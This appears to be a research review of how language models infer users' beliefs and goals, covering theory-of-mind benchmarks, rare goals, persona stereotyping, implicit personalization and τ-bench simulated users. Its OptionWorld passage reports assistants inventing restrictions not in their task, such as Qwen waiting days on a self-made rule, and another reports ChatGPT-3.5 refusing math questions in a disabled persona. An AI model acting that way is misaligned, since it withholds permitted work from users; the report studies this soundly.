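A model can also get a high score for the wrong reason. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 1,907 people on a range of tests. Llama 2 beat people at detecting a faux pas, where a speaker says something awkward without realising it. Follow-up tests suggested that the model may have done well only because it tended to assume speakers were ignorant.

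Models have since become good at the classic tasks, and researchers now dispute how they solve them. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, asked researchers to rule out simpler explanations such as learned associations. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, examined the internals of Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model. They found components that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same pattern appeared in tasks about outdated photographs, which don't involve anyone's beliefs. The model may therefore pass partly by detecting that something is out of date, although the researchers leave open whether it also uses mechanisms specific to reasoning about minds.

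### Recognising a belief and using it

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests separately whether a model can infer what someone believes and whether it can use that belief to predict and judge their behaviour. In one story, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier, but the crisps inside are mouldy. The model is asked whether Mary is aware of the mould and whether she will pay for the crisps or report it. It is then told that she paid and asked whether that was reasonable. Each question has two answers, so guessing would score 50%. A later version of the paper also tested GPT-5.

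| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |

GPT-5 almost always recognised that someone in Mary's position would not know about the problem, but in more than a third of the stories it wrongly predicted what that person would do. This error often occurs because the model attributes its own knowledge to the character. In another story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. When told to think step by step, GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and alert animal control because the toolbox contained a snake.

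Mistakes like this distort the likelihood used in goal inference. If an assistant expects anyone who dislikes mould to report it, and Mary pays instead, it may conclude that she doesn't mind mouldy crisps. The naive observer in the earlier bakery example made a similar mistake about Alice.

The low scores on judging behaviour are harder to interpret. GPT-4o scored 15.3%, far below chance, so it was not guessing. It usually called the behaviour unreasonable, perhaps because it took the question to be whether buying mouldy crisps is a good idea.

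Models often had the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it. When Gu and colleagues included a model's own answer about Mary's awareness in the next prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy in predicting what she would do rose from 67.0% to 96.9%, and GPT-4o's rose from 49.5% to 82.8%. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step raised its accuracy only to 62.8%. But a reminder works only if someone knows which belief to mention. The teacher probably believes that "the way it was" obviously includes the spelling, and an assistant that thought the complaint was about tone would have no reason to consider that belief.

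Saxena and colleagues found an even larger gap in a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. It recognised the mental state in 99.4% of the SimpleToM stories but predicted the behaviour in only 28.9%. A reminder raised that to 63.2%. Showing the model a related question and its answer raised its behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered its judgment score from 26.2% to 14.0%. On a different benchmark, OpenToM, the gap was at most 8.5 percentage points in all three models they tested, so SimpleToM may exaggerate the problem. Those three models were small, and GPT-5 is now old, so the gap may be narrower in the leading models.

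A model's predictions about people can also conflict with its inferences about them. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, described a character standing next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container held apples, oranges or both. GPT-4o predicted which container the character would open, given the character's tastes and beliefs about the contents. In a separate test, it was given the character's choice and inferred the tastes or beliefs behind it. These inferences did not match the ones that Bayes' rule derives from GPT-4o's predictions.

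The researchers then replaced the fruit with film genres and the distances with waiting times, keeping the logic the same. GPT-4o's inferences about what the character liked in the two versions had a correlation of only 0.18. The model may therefore lack a single set of assumptions about people that a developer could inspect and correct. Role-play, as in the original GOOD, could give different answers about a user than a direct question would. However, this was one model from 2024, and current ones may not be equally inconsistent.

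### What a shared answer leaves out

Language models wrote 3,600 stories for SimpleToM, and Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 that all three human annotators accepted. Many of the rejected stories were probably just badly written. A test with right answers needs a filter like this, but the filter also removes stories in which sensible people disagree about what the character would do.

A multiple-choice test doesn't show how common a model assumes an unusual goal to be. Suppose 1% of shoppers who carry a mouldy can to the cashier have noticed the mould and want to complain. A model that estimates 1% and a model that estimates one in a million would both answer that Mary will pay, and both would get full marks. But if each further clue were three times as likely when a shopper wants to complain, the first model would need five clues to switch its answer and the second would need thirteen.

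AutoToM's benchmark scores have the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues also included a normative assumption in the prompt they used to get likelihoods from the model, that someone who wants to help is likely to bring an object to where the other person wants it. Recorded choices between gambles avoid the problem of a single right answer because the record includes everyone who chose differently from the majority.

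Common expectations still matter. An assistant that doesn't know what most people want can't recognise a sign that someone wants something else.

### Hidden goals, pointed remarks and invented rules

Three papers from 2026 come closer to the teacher's situation, although none of them tests rare goals directly.

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) studies goals that a person leaves unsaid. In its example, someone asks a banking chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot pays immediately from the current account and triggers overdraft fees.

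The experiment used 500 planning problems in five domains, such as stacking blocks or operating satellites. Each person had two to six goals, for example that one block should end up on another. The researchers randomly withheld one to five of these from the robot. They also gave the person false beliefs about the starting situation, so the person's plan would not work in reality. A language model was given the robot's goals, both versions of the situation and the person's plan, and had to name all of the person's goals.

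None of the models asked a question unless told to. Without questions, Qwen3.5-27B named every withheld goal and added nothing extra in 15% to 56% of the problems it completed, depending on the domain. Gemma-4-26B did so in 8% to 32%. When the researchers told the models to ask questions, Gemma's score on the block problems rose from 18% to 55%, but Qwen's changed by at most 8 points in any domain. Both models also invented more goals. The share of Qwen's answers that included goals the person didn't have rose from 11% without questions to 36% with them.

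The "person" who answered questions was another language model that had the full list of goals. It sometimes recited the list and sometimes gave false information, so the results may not carry over to questions put to real users. Because the researchers withheld goals at random, a hidden goal was no more unusual than one the robot had been given. The study therefore tests unstated goals rather than unusual ones, and it shows that models can miss many unstated goals even when given the person's whole plan.

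People can also reveal that something is unusual by bothering to mention it. Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Hey, guess what*: a speaker says that Anahita thanked her boss and adds, "And hey, guess what, she meant it!" Most people who thank their boss mean it, so a listener may conclude that Anahita usually doesn't. The researchers call this an atypicality inference.

An assistant needs a similar skill. Suppose 1% of people want their mistakes kept, and 30% of them would write "please leave my spelling alone", compared with 0.1% of people who want clean text. That request is 300 times as likely to come from a person who wants mistakes kept as from a person who wants clean text, so it raises the probability that the writer wants them kept from 1% to 75%. An assistant that expects people to say such things at random would miss most of that evidence.

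Chi and colleagues built 2,354 examples, each with an event, a typical follow-up and an atypical one. About 900 people in the United States rated how likely the follow-ups were, either in general or after a short dialogue. The researchers compared these ratings with those from 28 combinations of model and method and found low agreement on what is typical. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, only GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored above 0.4 for both kinds of follow-up (0.43 for typical and 0.51 for atypical).

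GPT-4o wrote most of the follow-ups, and people's ratings of them show a similar weakness. Raters put the two follow-ups in the intended order in 80% of the generated examples, but called the typical one likely and the atypical one unlikely in only 36%. The instructions partly explain this, because they asked for a less typical event, not necessarily an unlikely one.

People consistently inferred that an event was unusual for that person only when the speaker added emphasis, and they did so more often when the remark was snarky. When the speaker mentioned a typical event plainly, people tended to conclude that it was more usual for that person. Only 6 of the 28 combinations showed statistically significant inferences towards both typical and atypical, and four of those were larger models that reasoned step by step. The study is about how typical events are, so it doesn't test rare goals.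 It does test whether a model can infer from a remark that someone differs from other people, which an assistant would have to do with the teacher.

*OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models as personal assistants over 60 simulated days. The assistants had to discover problems for themselves, such as an insurer listing a premium as unpaid despite a bank receipt, and deal with them before a deadline. Six systems each attempted all 192 problems three times. Success rates ranged from 23.6% for Grok 4.6 to 61.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

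The researchers classified 1,936 failures by their main cause. In 18.9% of them (about 366 cases, or roughly one in ten of all attempts), the assistant had imposed a restriction that was not in the task. The share ranged from 2.4% of classified failures for Astra to 29.8% for Qwen, but Astra ran in a different software set-up from the others, which may explain some of the difference.

In one case, Qwen asked for a rent review and received a message that its evidence did not match the procedure. It guessed that another record was missing and saved a note to retry once that record arrived. Five days later it was still following that note and waiting, although nobody had asked for the record.

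In a follow-up experiment, researchers gave Qwen3-Max a false note forbidding contact with the people it needed to ask. The model made a permitted inquiry in 5 of 60 trials with the original note, 8 of 60 when the researchers reworded the note without changing its meaning, and 60 of 60 when they corrected it. It also respected every genuine ban on contact. It acted sensibly given its notes, but did not check the false ban against its actual permissions.

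OptionWorld doesn't test rare goals either. Some of its tasks require the assistant to find out a user's preferences, but the restrictions concern procedures and permissions. OptionWorld doesn't measure how often an assistant makes a similar error about a person's wishes, such as assuming that a text must have correct spelling.

### An experiment on how rare a goal is

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an experiment on rare goals. Each planning problem listed about 14 possible goals on average, and the model saw between 10% and 100% of the actions someone took. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those tied for first place. GPT-4o was correct 44% of the time with 10% of the actions and 45% with all of them, while GPT-5.4 improved from 47% to 79%. A conventional planning method improved from 45%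 to 99%.

The researchers conclude that GPT-4o stayed anchored to its prior assumptions. More evidence shortened its list of tied goals in all four domains, but did not make the list more likely to contain the right one. The experiment can't show whether the problem is worse for rare goals, because nobody knows how often people want one arrangement of blocks rather than another.

None of these studies varies how rare a goal is while holding the evidence fixed, and perhaps nobody has done so. The experiment could work like this:

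1. Survey an assistant's users to find goals that, say, half of them have, a tenth have and a hundredth have.
2. Give people with each goal the same menu of messages and record which they would send. Pick messages that people with the goal send three times as often as other users do.
3. Ask the model how probable the goal is before it sees the message, and again afterwards.

The strength of the evidence then comes from people's choices, not from the model. Bayes' rule gives the correct answers, shown here for messages of two strengths.

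| Share of users with the goal | After a message that favours it 3 to 1 | After a message that favours it 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 99% |
| 10% | 25% | 92% |
| 1% | 3% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 9% |

A model can be right to give a rare goal a low probability, because the same evidence leaves a rare goal less probable than a common one. A test should therefore measure how much a message changes the odds. A message that is three times as likely from users who have the goal as from users who don't should triple the odds, whether half of users have the goal or one in a thousand. If the model triples the odds of common goals but raises those of rare goals by only a fifth, it is giving too little weight to evidence from people with unusual goals, as in the earlier 26-message case. If it triples the odds for both common and rare goals but starts them too low, the error is only in its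 prior.

Rare goals may also be harder to describe, or appear less often in the text that models learn from. To separate these effects from rarity, researchers could test the same goal in one setting where it is rare and another where it is common. For example, few users want spelling mistakes kept, but people transcribing old letters often do. The researchers would have to check that both groups use the test messages in the same way. They could also tell the model how common each goal actually is in half of the trials. If its errors disappeared in those trials, they would have come from its assumptions about people rather than its arithmetic.

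Because models can state a belief correctly and then fail to use it, the experiment should also record what the assistant does with the text. Finding participants would be the main expense. If one user in a hundred has a goal, researchers would have to screen about 10,000 users to find 100 who have it. Assigning the goal to volunteers would be much cheaper, but it would only show how people imagine asking for something they don't want.

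## Stereotypes in simulated personas and in the model's picture of its user

Researchers who cannot recruit enough people with a rare goal can have a language model play them instead. They give the model a persona, which is a description of someone, such as a 45-year-old Catholic woman with a degree, and tell it to answer as that person would. Survey organisations have asked the same questions of real people who fit each description, so researchers can compare the answers to check the model's assumptions about people. In an ordinary chat nobody gives the model a persona, but it may infer one from hints about the user, and its assumptions about such people then affect the help it gives.

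### How researchers compare personas with real people

A typical test uses a large survey, such as the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. Researchers put a respondent's age, sex, education and so on into a prompt, ask the model the survey's questions, and compare its answers with the real ones. They can compare single answers, the share of people who gave each answer, or the differences between groups. A model may do well on one of these comparisons and badly on another.

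Language models are best at estimating the overall share of people who give each answer. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested four models on the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. When the models gave a probability for each possible answer, their estimates of American opinion were very close to the real distribution, with a divergence of 0.011 to 0.023, where 0 means identical. They were much worse at predicting individuals' answers. The researchers compared them with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among people with similar demographic details. The table was right 58.9% of the time on the American questions, and no model was more accurate. On the World Values Survey, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table.

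Models simulate a person more accurately when they are given more information about that person. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) cites agents based on two-hour interviews, which reproduced people's General Social Survey answers 85% as accurately as the people did two weeks later. For example, if people repeated 80% of their own answers, such an agent would get 68% right. Kinzinger (2026) used survey records to simulate individual respondents, and the best version was 78.8% accurate on questions the model had not seen. This makes sense, because a model given two hours of someone's own words can rely less on guesses based on their group.

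Matching the totals for each question does not guarantee that the simulated people resemble real ones. In a town, half the residents might answer yes to two questions and the other half no to both. A simulation in which half the people say yes only to the first question and half only to the second would get both totals right, but nobody in it would answer like a resident. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, looked for this problem in two American surveys, using 100 questions from each. They measured how far each real person was from the most similar simulated one, focusing on the people who were hardest to match. On their scale, a second sample of real people would score about 1, and higher scores are worse. In the main tests, six models scored between 1.20 and 1.37. Drawing every answer at random from the real totals scored 1.16 on one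 survey and 1.25 on the other, better than all six models on each survey. Its access to the real totals was an advantage, but it ignored how each person's answers were related.

### People whose views are unusual for their group

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) tested whether models can play people who differ from their group. Each persona combined a view with one of six groups: liberals, conservatives, men, women, Black Americans and white Americans. The researchers used Pew data to find views that were more or less common in each group. For example, supporting a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants is typical of liberals, but supporting higher military spending is not.

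Seven models wrote 50 statements for each persona. GPT-4 then judged which of two opposing views each statement supported. A model's "steerability" is the percentage of its statements that supported the view in the prompt. The table shows averages over the seven models.

| Topic | View with no group named | View common in the group | View unusual for the group | Gap between common and unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
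| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% | 16.6 points |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% | 7.9 points |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% | 4.7 points |

On average, the seven models, all now old, were 9.7 percentage points less steerable towards people whose views were unusual for their group. Although the prompt stated the view outright, about a quarter of the statements supported the other side when a political view was unusual for the group. The gap varied a lot between models. On politics, steerability fell from 90% to 64% for Tulu 2 7B, a small open model, and from 100% to 84% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which showed no drop on gender.

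In the Pew data, 44.5% of Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. People who fit their group on every question may be less common than people who don't.

Using a language model as the judge posed only a small risk of making the test circular. GPT-4 only had to match a statement to one of two written views, and its labels agreed closely with those of human raters on a sample of 1,200 statements.

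Further training with human feedback made models more steerable but made their statements less varied. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most steerable of the seven models, and by one measure its statements were about half as varied as those of the next least varied model. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) reports that this kind of training can also entrench a viewpoint, so that it hardly changes from one simulated person to another.

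### What the steerability gap does to the likelihood

The original GOOD gets its likelihoods from a model that role-plays someone with each goal. Suppose this model also has an idea of the user's group, and sometimes slips into playing a typical member. Let s be how often it slips, and let r be the correct likelihood ratio in favour of the atypical goal over the typical one. The ratio that the system actually uses is then:

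(1 − s) × r + s

If the model slips a quarter of the time, as in the political personas, a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1 falls to 2.5 to 1. A goal that one user in a hundred has would then need six messages to pass 50% probability, instead of five at the correct ratio. The model would have to slip nine times in ten to reduce the ratio to 1.2 to 1, as in the earlier 26-message case. No rate of slipping can turn evidence for the atypical goal into evidence against it.

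On this simple account, the steerability gap distorts the likelihood only modestly. Narrowness could distort it more. A model that always plays an atypical person in the same way gives a low probability to everything else such a person might say. If a real atypical user expresses the same wish differently, their words could then count as evidence that they are typical. Liu, Diab and Fried found that statements for unusual personas were only slightly less varied than those for typical ones. But they had no statements by real people for comparison, so they could not tell whether the models covered the ways such people actually talk.

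### Whether unusual combinations are harder to simulate

Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, found instead that rare combinations of traits were no harder to simulate than common ones after correcting for noise in the survey data. They gave eight models personas with one, two or three traits and compared the results with real subgroups in 15 rounds of Pew's panel. Rare combinations such as Republican atheists at first seemed to produce the largest errors, but a survey contains few Republican atheists, so its estimate of their opinions is imprecise. To match that estimate, 27.7% of the simulated Republican atheists would have had to change their answers. The researchers attributed 9.9 points of this to survey noise, which left 17.8 points, less than the average for a typical profile.

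They suggest that uncorrected noise may explain earlier reports of a penalty for unusual personas. Noise is unlikely to explain the 9.7-point gap, because Liu, Diab and Fried scored each statement against the view in the prompt, not against the answers of a small subgroup. Their study also paired a group with a stated view unusual for it, whereas the other study combined two groups and asked about something else. A model could predict every combination of groups equally badly and still pull a stated view towards what is normal for a group.

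Rennard and Xypolopoulos found a more general failure, in which a model given two traits mostly uses one. Among real people, the effects of two traits on opinion roughly add up. If members of one group are 10 points more likely than average to support a policy, and members of another are 4 points less likely, people in both groups tend to be about 6 points more likely. The researchers tested whether models' errors for a two-trait persona were closer to the sum of their errors for each trait or to their errors for one trait alone. One trait alone was the better match in 75% to 82% of cases. For GPT-4o-mini, this figure would have been about 40% if the model had combined the traits perfectly, and about 84% if it had ignored one of them completely.

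Newer models had the same problem. GPT-5.5's errors were about a third smaller than GPT-4o-mini's on the same questions, but a single trait was still the better match 79% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. Instructions to integrate both traits or to reason step by step did not help the models that received them.

The models also kept race and religion less often than real opinions would justify, although these traits mattered most to people's answers. Two small open models had this bias before any training to act as an assistant, so it probably came from the text they learned from. If models treat users the same way, someone whose membership in a second group makes them unusual for the first will look like a typical member of whichever group the model keeps.

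### Groups that look too alike or too different

Researchers use "flattening" to describe two errors, making members of the same group too similar to each other and making different groups too similar. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* cites 2025 work that found the first error when models given a demographic identity reduced a varied group to a single stereotype.

In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) gave models a respondent's demographic profile and eight of that person's earlier answers, then had them predict the person's answers to other questions. In the median model, the predicted differences between groups were about a fifth of their real size. For example, the share of people who did not want the government to make economic inequality a priority was 20 percentage points lower among Black respondents than among white respondents, but seven of the eleven main models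 put the two groups within 5 points of each other.

The models reversed some group differences. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing adequate retirement income, but seven models showed atheists as more likely to say so. The median model reproduced 76% of the group differences in people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, but only 22% of those in their opinions.

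Wang and colleagues also swapped the profiles, so that the model saw one person's earlier answers alongside someone else's demographic details. In reality, people with household incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely than people with incomes of $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. After the swap, the median model's answers differed by 51 points between people labelled with these two incomes and by 2 points between people who actually had them, so the answers followed the label and drew little on what the person had said.

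Eight answers on other topics may not reveal much about whether someone owns shares, so some reliance on the label is reasonable. But a conventional statistical model, fitted to other people's survey answers and given the same swapped profiles, drew more on the respondents' own answers. It reproduced 27% of the real group differences on the Pew survey, compared with 12% for the median language model. For someone with an atypical goal, a language model that underuses the evidence they have already given is a more serious problem than an inaccurate prior.

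Chen and colleagues found that models exaggerate group differences. Political views account for about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60% to 69% in the models.

One reason for such exaggeration is that a model can make the members of a group too similar to each other. Suppose 45% of one group and 55% of another agree with a statement. If the groups are equally large, group membership accounts for 1% of the variation in answers. If a model gives every member the most common answer in their group, 0% of the first group and 100% of the second will agree, and group membership will account for all of the variation. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues also found exaggeration when models gave a probability for each answer.

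How models stereotype probably also depends on the trait. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that GPT-4o-mini made political party nearly twice as influential as it really is, but did not exaggerate the influence of race. The most extreme examples from Chen and colleagues concern politics, while Wang and colleagues found the most flattening for religion and ethnic origin. Simply telling models to pay less attention to groups, or more, would therefore fix some of these errors and worsen others.

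### Personas that change what a model can do

*Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can reject a stereotype when asked about it and still act on it. The study had models answer questions in subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine while playing 19 personas. ChatGPT-3.5 answered, when asked directly, that physical disability has nothing to do with ability in mathematics, but when told to play a physically disabled person, it often refused to answer mathematical questions and cited the disability. With that persona, its accuracy over 24 sets of questions was about a third lower than with no persona, and refusals made up 58% of its errors.

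In ChatGPT-3.5, 80% of the personas lowered accuracy on at least one set of questions. In GPT-4 Turbo, the least affected of the four models, 42% did. Telling ChatGPT-3.5 not to make stereotypical assumptions had little effect.

One of the three persona prompts told the model to mirror the person's "knowledge and abilities", which may have led it to estimate how able the person is. But Gupta and colleagues also tested an "average human" persona, and it did better than the disabled one, so the low estimate for disabled people came from the model itself.

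Some researchers have hoped that a kinder persona would instead make a model fairer. In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) told three models to act as someone high or low in each of six personality traits, then measured how much more positively the models wrote about some groups than others. For GPT-4o-mini, an agreeable persona narrowed the gap between racial groups by 0.11 on a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, but a persona high in openness widened the gap between religious groups by 0.09.

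Feng and colleagues conclude that such personas redistribute bias more than they reduce it. That describes GPT-4o-mini well, but only a small minority of the 144 combinations they tested showed a reliable change in either direction. More often, the tone changed for every group while the gaps between groups stayed much the same. The personas described personality rather than demographic groups, so the findings may not apply to a model told that it is, for example, an elderly Hispanic man.

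### How a guess about the user becomes a guess about the goal

In ordinary use, the user is a real person, and the model has to work out who they are. "Implicit personalization" means changing answers based on traits that the model has guessed from cues in the conversation. The model can infer a trait, use it to infer what the user wants, and then give an answer that may be better or worse as a result.

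The first two steps fit into Bayes' rule. Write d for a trait, such as being a teacher:

P(g|u) = Σ P(g|u,d) P(d|u), where the sum runs over every possible trait

Suppose that 2% of the people who paste misspelled text into an assistant are teachers, and that 30% of these teachers want the mistakes kept, compared with 0.5% of everyone else. The probability that a user wants the mistakes kept is then about 1%, as in the earlier example. If the user mentions being a teacher, the probability rises to 30%. If the assistant instead assumes the user is a pupil because the text is about dinosaurs, the probability falls to 0.5%.

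A user's traits are therefore useful evidence of what they want, and an assistant that ignored them would serve the teacher worse. But a model can misidentify the user or misjudge what the user wants, and either error can occur without the other. It may correctly identify a teacher and then assume that teachers always want perfect spelling. It may also mistake the teacher for a pupil and still give a suitable answer.

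### What models infer about the user

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, studied whether a model draws conclusions about users from stereotyped interests alone. Some earlier researchers had used conversations written by a language model told to portray a certain kind of user. Such conversations already contain that model's stereotypes, which makes it hard to tell how another model responds to them.

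Neplenbroek and colleagues avoided this problem by building the user's side of 14,000 conversations from templates. In each conversation, the user says hello, with or without stating a demographic trait, and then asks for six pieces of advice. A user might mention often eating miso soup and ask what other foods to try. The researchers took the stereotyped foods, drinks and hobbies from social science articles, and the stereotyped character traits from an existing test of bias. Other conversations used neutral items such as bread. The demographic traits covered age, gender, race and social class. The study tested three small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

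To see what the models had inferred, the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a trait from a model's internal activity. They trained the probes on the opening greetings, where the correct label was known, and included a "no information" label for greetings that mentioned no trait. They then applied the probes to later parts of the conversation.

In Gemma, when the user had not stated a race but mentioned things stereotypically associated with Asian people, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the content was neutral. The effect was weaker in Llama, where the figure rose from zero with neutral content to 24.6% with stereotypical content.

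The 98.8% is a share of conversations, not a measure of how sure Gemma was. Gemma's probe became more erratic as neutral conversations went on, and for age it tended to drift towards "child" without any cue. But a second measure, based on which group the model assigned the highest probability as a description of the user, also showed significant effects of stereotypes.

Probing a model can't show how much inference is too much. People who often eat miso soup may be somewhat more likely than average to be Asian, and by Bayes' rule a model should take that into account. The study did not compare the models' inferences with the actual demographics of people who have these interests. The researchers object partly on ethical grounds, arguing that a model should not assume a person's identity from stereotypes alone and that users should know when it makes such an inference.

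That defence does not work when users have already said who they are. The models mostly retained a stated identity while the conversation stayed neutral, but stereotyped content sometimes overrode it. Gemma was the worst affected. When white users mentioned interests associated with another race, its probe picked that race more often than the stated one. Something similar happened with non-binary users and gender stereotypes. In the cases where the probe picked the stereotyped group more often, it did so 56% to 74% of the time and picked the stated group 24% to 39% of the time. In Llama, the probe picked the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. This would be like the teacher mentioning their job at the start and the assistant losing track of it after a few childish sentences.

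Direct questions revealed almost nothing about the models' assumptions. When users asked about a trait they had not stated, with questions such as "What is my race?", no model named the stereotyped group more than 2% of the time. Indirect requests revealed more. After a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, Llama wrote a story about the user attending a festival "from my culture", with Korean street food and K-pop. As with ChatGPT-3.5 on disability, the models' responses reflected assumptions that the models did not state when asked, so a developer who checked for stereotypes by questioning the model would probably miss them.

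The researchers also used the probes to intervene. While a model was answering, they added a multiple of the direction in its internal activity that corresponded to a group. When users had stated an identity, this intervention left the stated group with the highest probability in the model by the end of more than 77% of conversations, and of all conversations for many groups. When the multiple was too large, the answer contained only the group's name.

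The method worked when users had stated their identity. When they hadn't, the researchers steered towards "no information" instead, to stop the model guessing. This mostly failed, and answers to indirect requests mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. There may be no single internal direction for having no opinion about someone, or greetings may have been the wrong place to look for it.

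*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses more natural conversations written by GPT-4o, which again reflect a model's assumptions about how people talk. But each conversation has a matched version in which neutral filler replaces the identity cues, which helps isolate the effect of those cues.

### What models conclude from a trait

Detecting "Asian" with a probe does not show that the model will misjudge what the user wants. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), a benchmark in which models must infer users' preferences from conversation histories, comes closer to measuring such misjudgments. Models averaged 48.9% accuracy on preferences that fit a common stereotype, 41.6% on neutral ones and 33.0% on those that went against a stereotype. The researchers suspect that models rely more on what is usual in a population than on how the individual behaves.

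That could explain the gap, but a system with an accurate prior would also do worse on rare preferences when the clues are weak. When a conversation mentioned somebody else's preferences, models told these apart from the user's own only 17.5% of the time, which is harder to explain by an accurate prior.

Politics offers another test of this step, because people often assume that someone's view on one issue predicts their view on another. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, either typical Republican or typical Democratic opinions on gun rights, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, without naming a party. They entered the opinions either as custom instructions, which ChatGPT applies to every chat, or through its memory of past conversations. In new chats, they asked it eight questions on other subjects.

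The answers changed in the expected direction. When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT recommended securing the border to the user with Republican custom instructions and investing in clean energy to the user with Democratic ones. When asked how to improve the world, it again recommended border security to the Republican user, along with church programmes. None of the four opinions had mentioned immigration, so ChatGPT seems to have filled in the rest of a typical Republican's views. Its answers to questions about recent news and science did not clearly differ between the users.

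This was a small study, and for most questions the researchers compared one answer per set-up. The wording also varied a lot by chance. On their measure of shared vocabulary, the two Republican versions (one using memory, the other custom instructions) were no more similar to each other (0.23) than the Republican and Democratic versions were (0.24). The border advice is therefore better evidence than any general difference in vocabulary.

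Each set of opinions was also typical of one party throughout. The study did not test a user who supports gun rights and wants more immigration, although the Pew figures suggest that many people have such mixed views. ChatGPT would misjudge this user by giving advice suited to a typical Republican. The user might not realise that their opinion about guns had influenced an answer about improving the world.

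### Whether users get worse answers

The third step is about the quality of the answers. The ChatGPT study shows that answers changed but not that they got worse, because its questions about improving America have no correct answers. Gupta and colleagues measured quality using questions with right answers, but their model was playing a disabled person, not helping one. It might still answer a disabled user's math question correctly.

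Neplenbroek and colleagues cite two studies that come closer. In one, a model gave longer and more detailed answers to users it inferred were men than to users it inferred were women. In the other, recommendations of neighbourhoods and colleges matched where white users live and study better than where Black users do. Both measures are imperfect, because a longer answer is not always a better one, and a system could do well on the second measure by recommending the places where each user's group already lives.

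The effect on real users over time is also unclear. *Tailored to you* (2026), a longitudinal study of personalised models, gave the models summaries of past conversations or survey-based descriptions of users, and told them not to speculate further about the participants. That instruction made the experiment better controlled, but it excluded the guesses that ordinary assistants make about their users unprompted.

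## Trials that compare simulated users with real people

Simulated users let developers test an assistant on the same task many times at little cost, but the results depend on how a language model imitates the way customers talk. Several research teams have measured this effect by giving real people the same tasks.

### How a τ-bench task works

Much of this work uses *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. At 2024 prices, one attempt at a shop task cost about $0.38 for the assistant and $0.23 for the simulated customer, so the researchers could afford to repeat each task many times.

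In one task the customer is Mei Davis. Her instructions, which the assistant can't see, are to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. She is also in debt, sad and very brief. The test runs as follows:

1. The simulated customer makes a request and answers the assistant's questions.
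2. The assistant looks up the order and the shop's rules, which allow only one return or exchange per delivered order.
3. The assistant should tell Mei that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, and then process the return.
4. When the customer ends the conversation, a program compares the shop's database with the correct final state and searches the assistant's messages for both amounts. The task scores 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise.

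People wrote Mei's goal in advance, as in GOOD's small evaluation, but here no language model grades the result. A model still simulates how someone with her goal would talk.

A model also influenced the wording of the tasks. Each instruction had to lead to a single correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues tried their drafts on an assistant running GPT-4 Turbo and reworded them until they found no ambiguity. They acknowledge some "implicit bias" from this. If GPT-4 Turbo misread a request, they probably made it clearer, so the benchmark is unlikely to contain many requests like the teacher's.

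### The same tasks with people in four countries

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first varied only the model that played the customer. The assistant was always GPT-4o, and it attempted all 115 shop tasks three times with each simulated customer. It succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could therefore raise the assistant's score by almost 9 points without improving the assistant. The researchers could not rule out that newer models had seen the public tasks in training.

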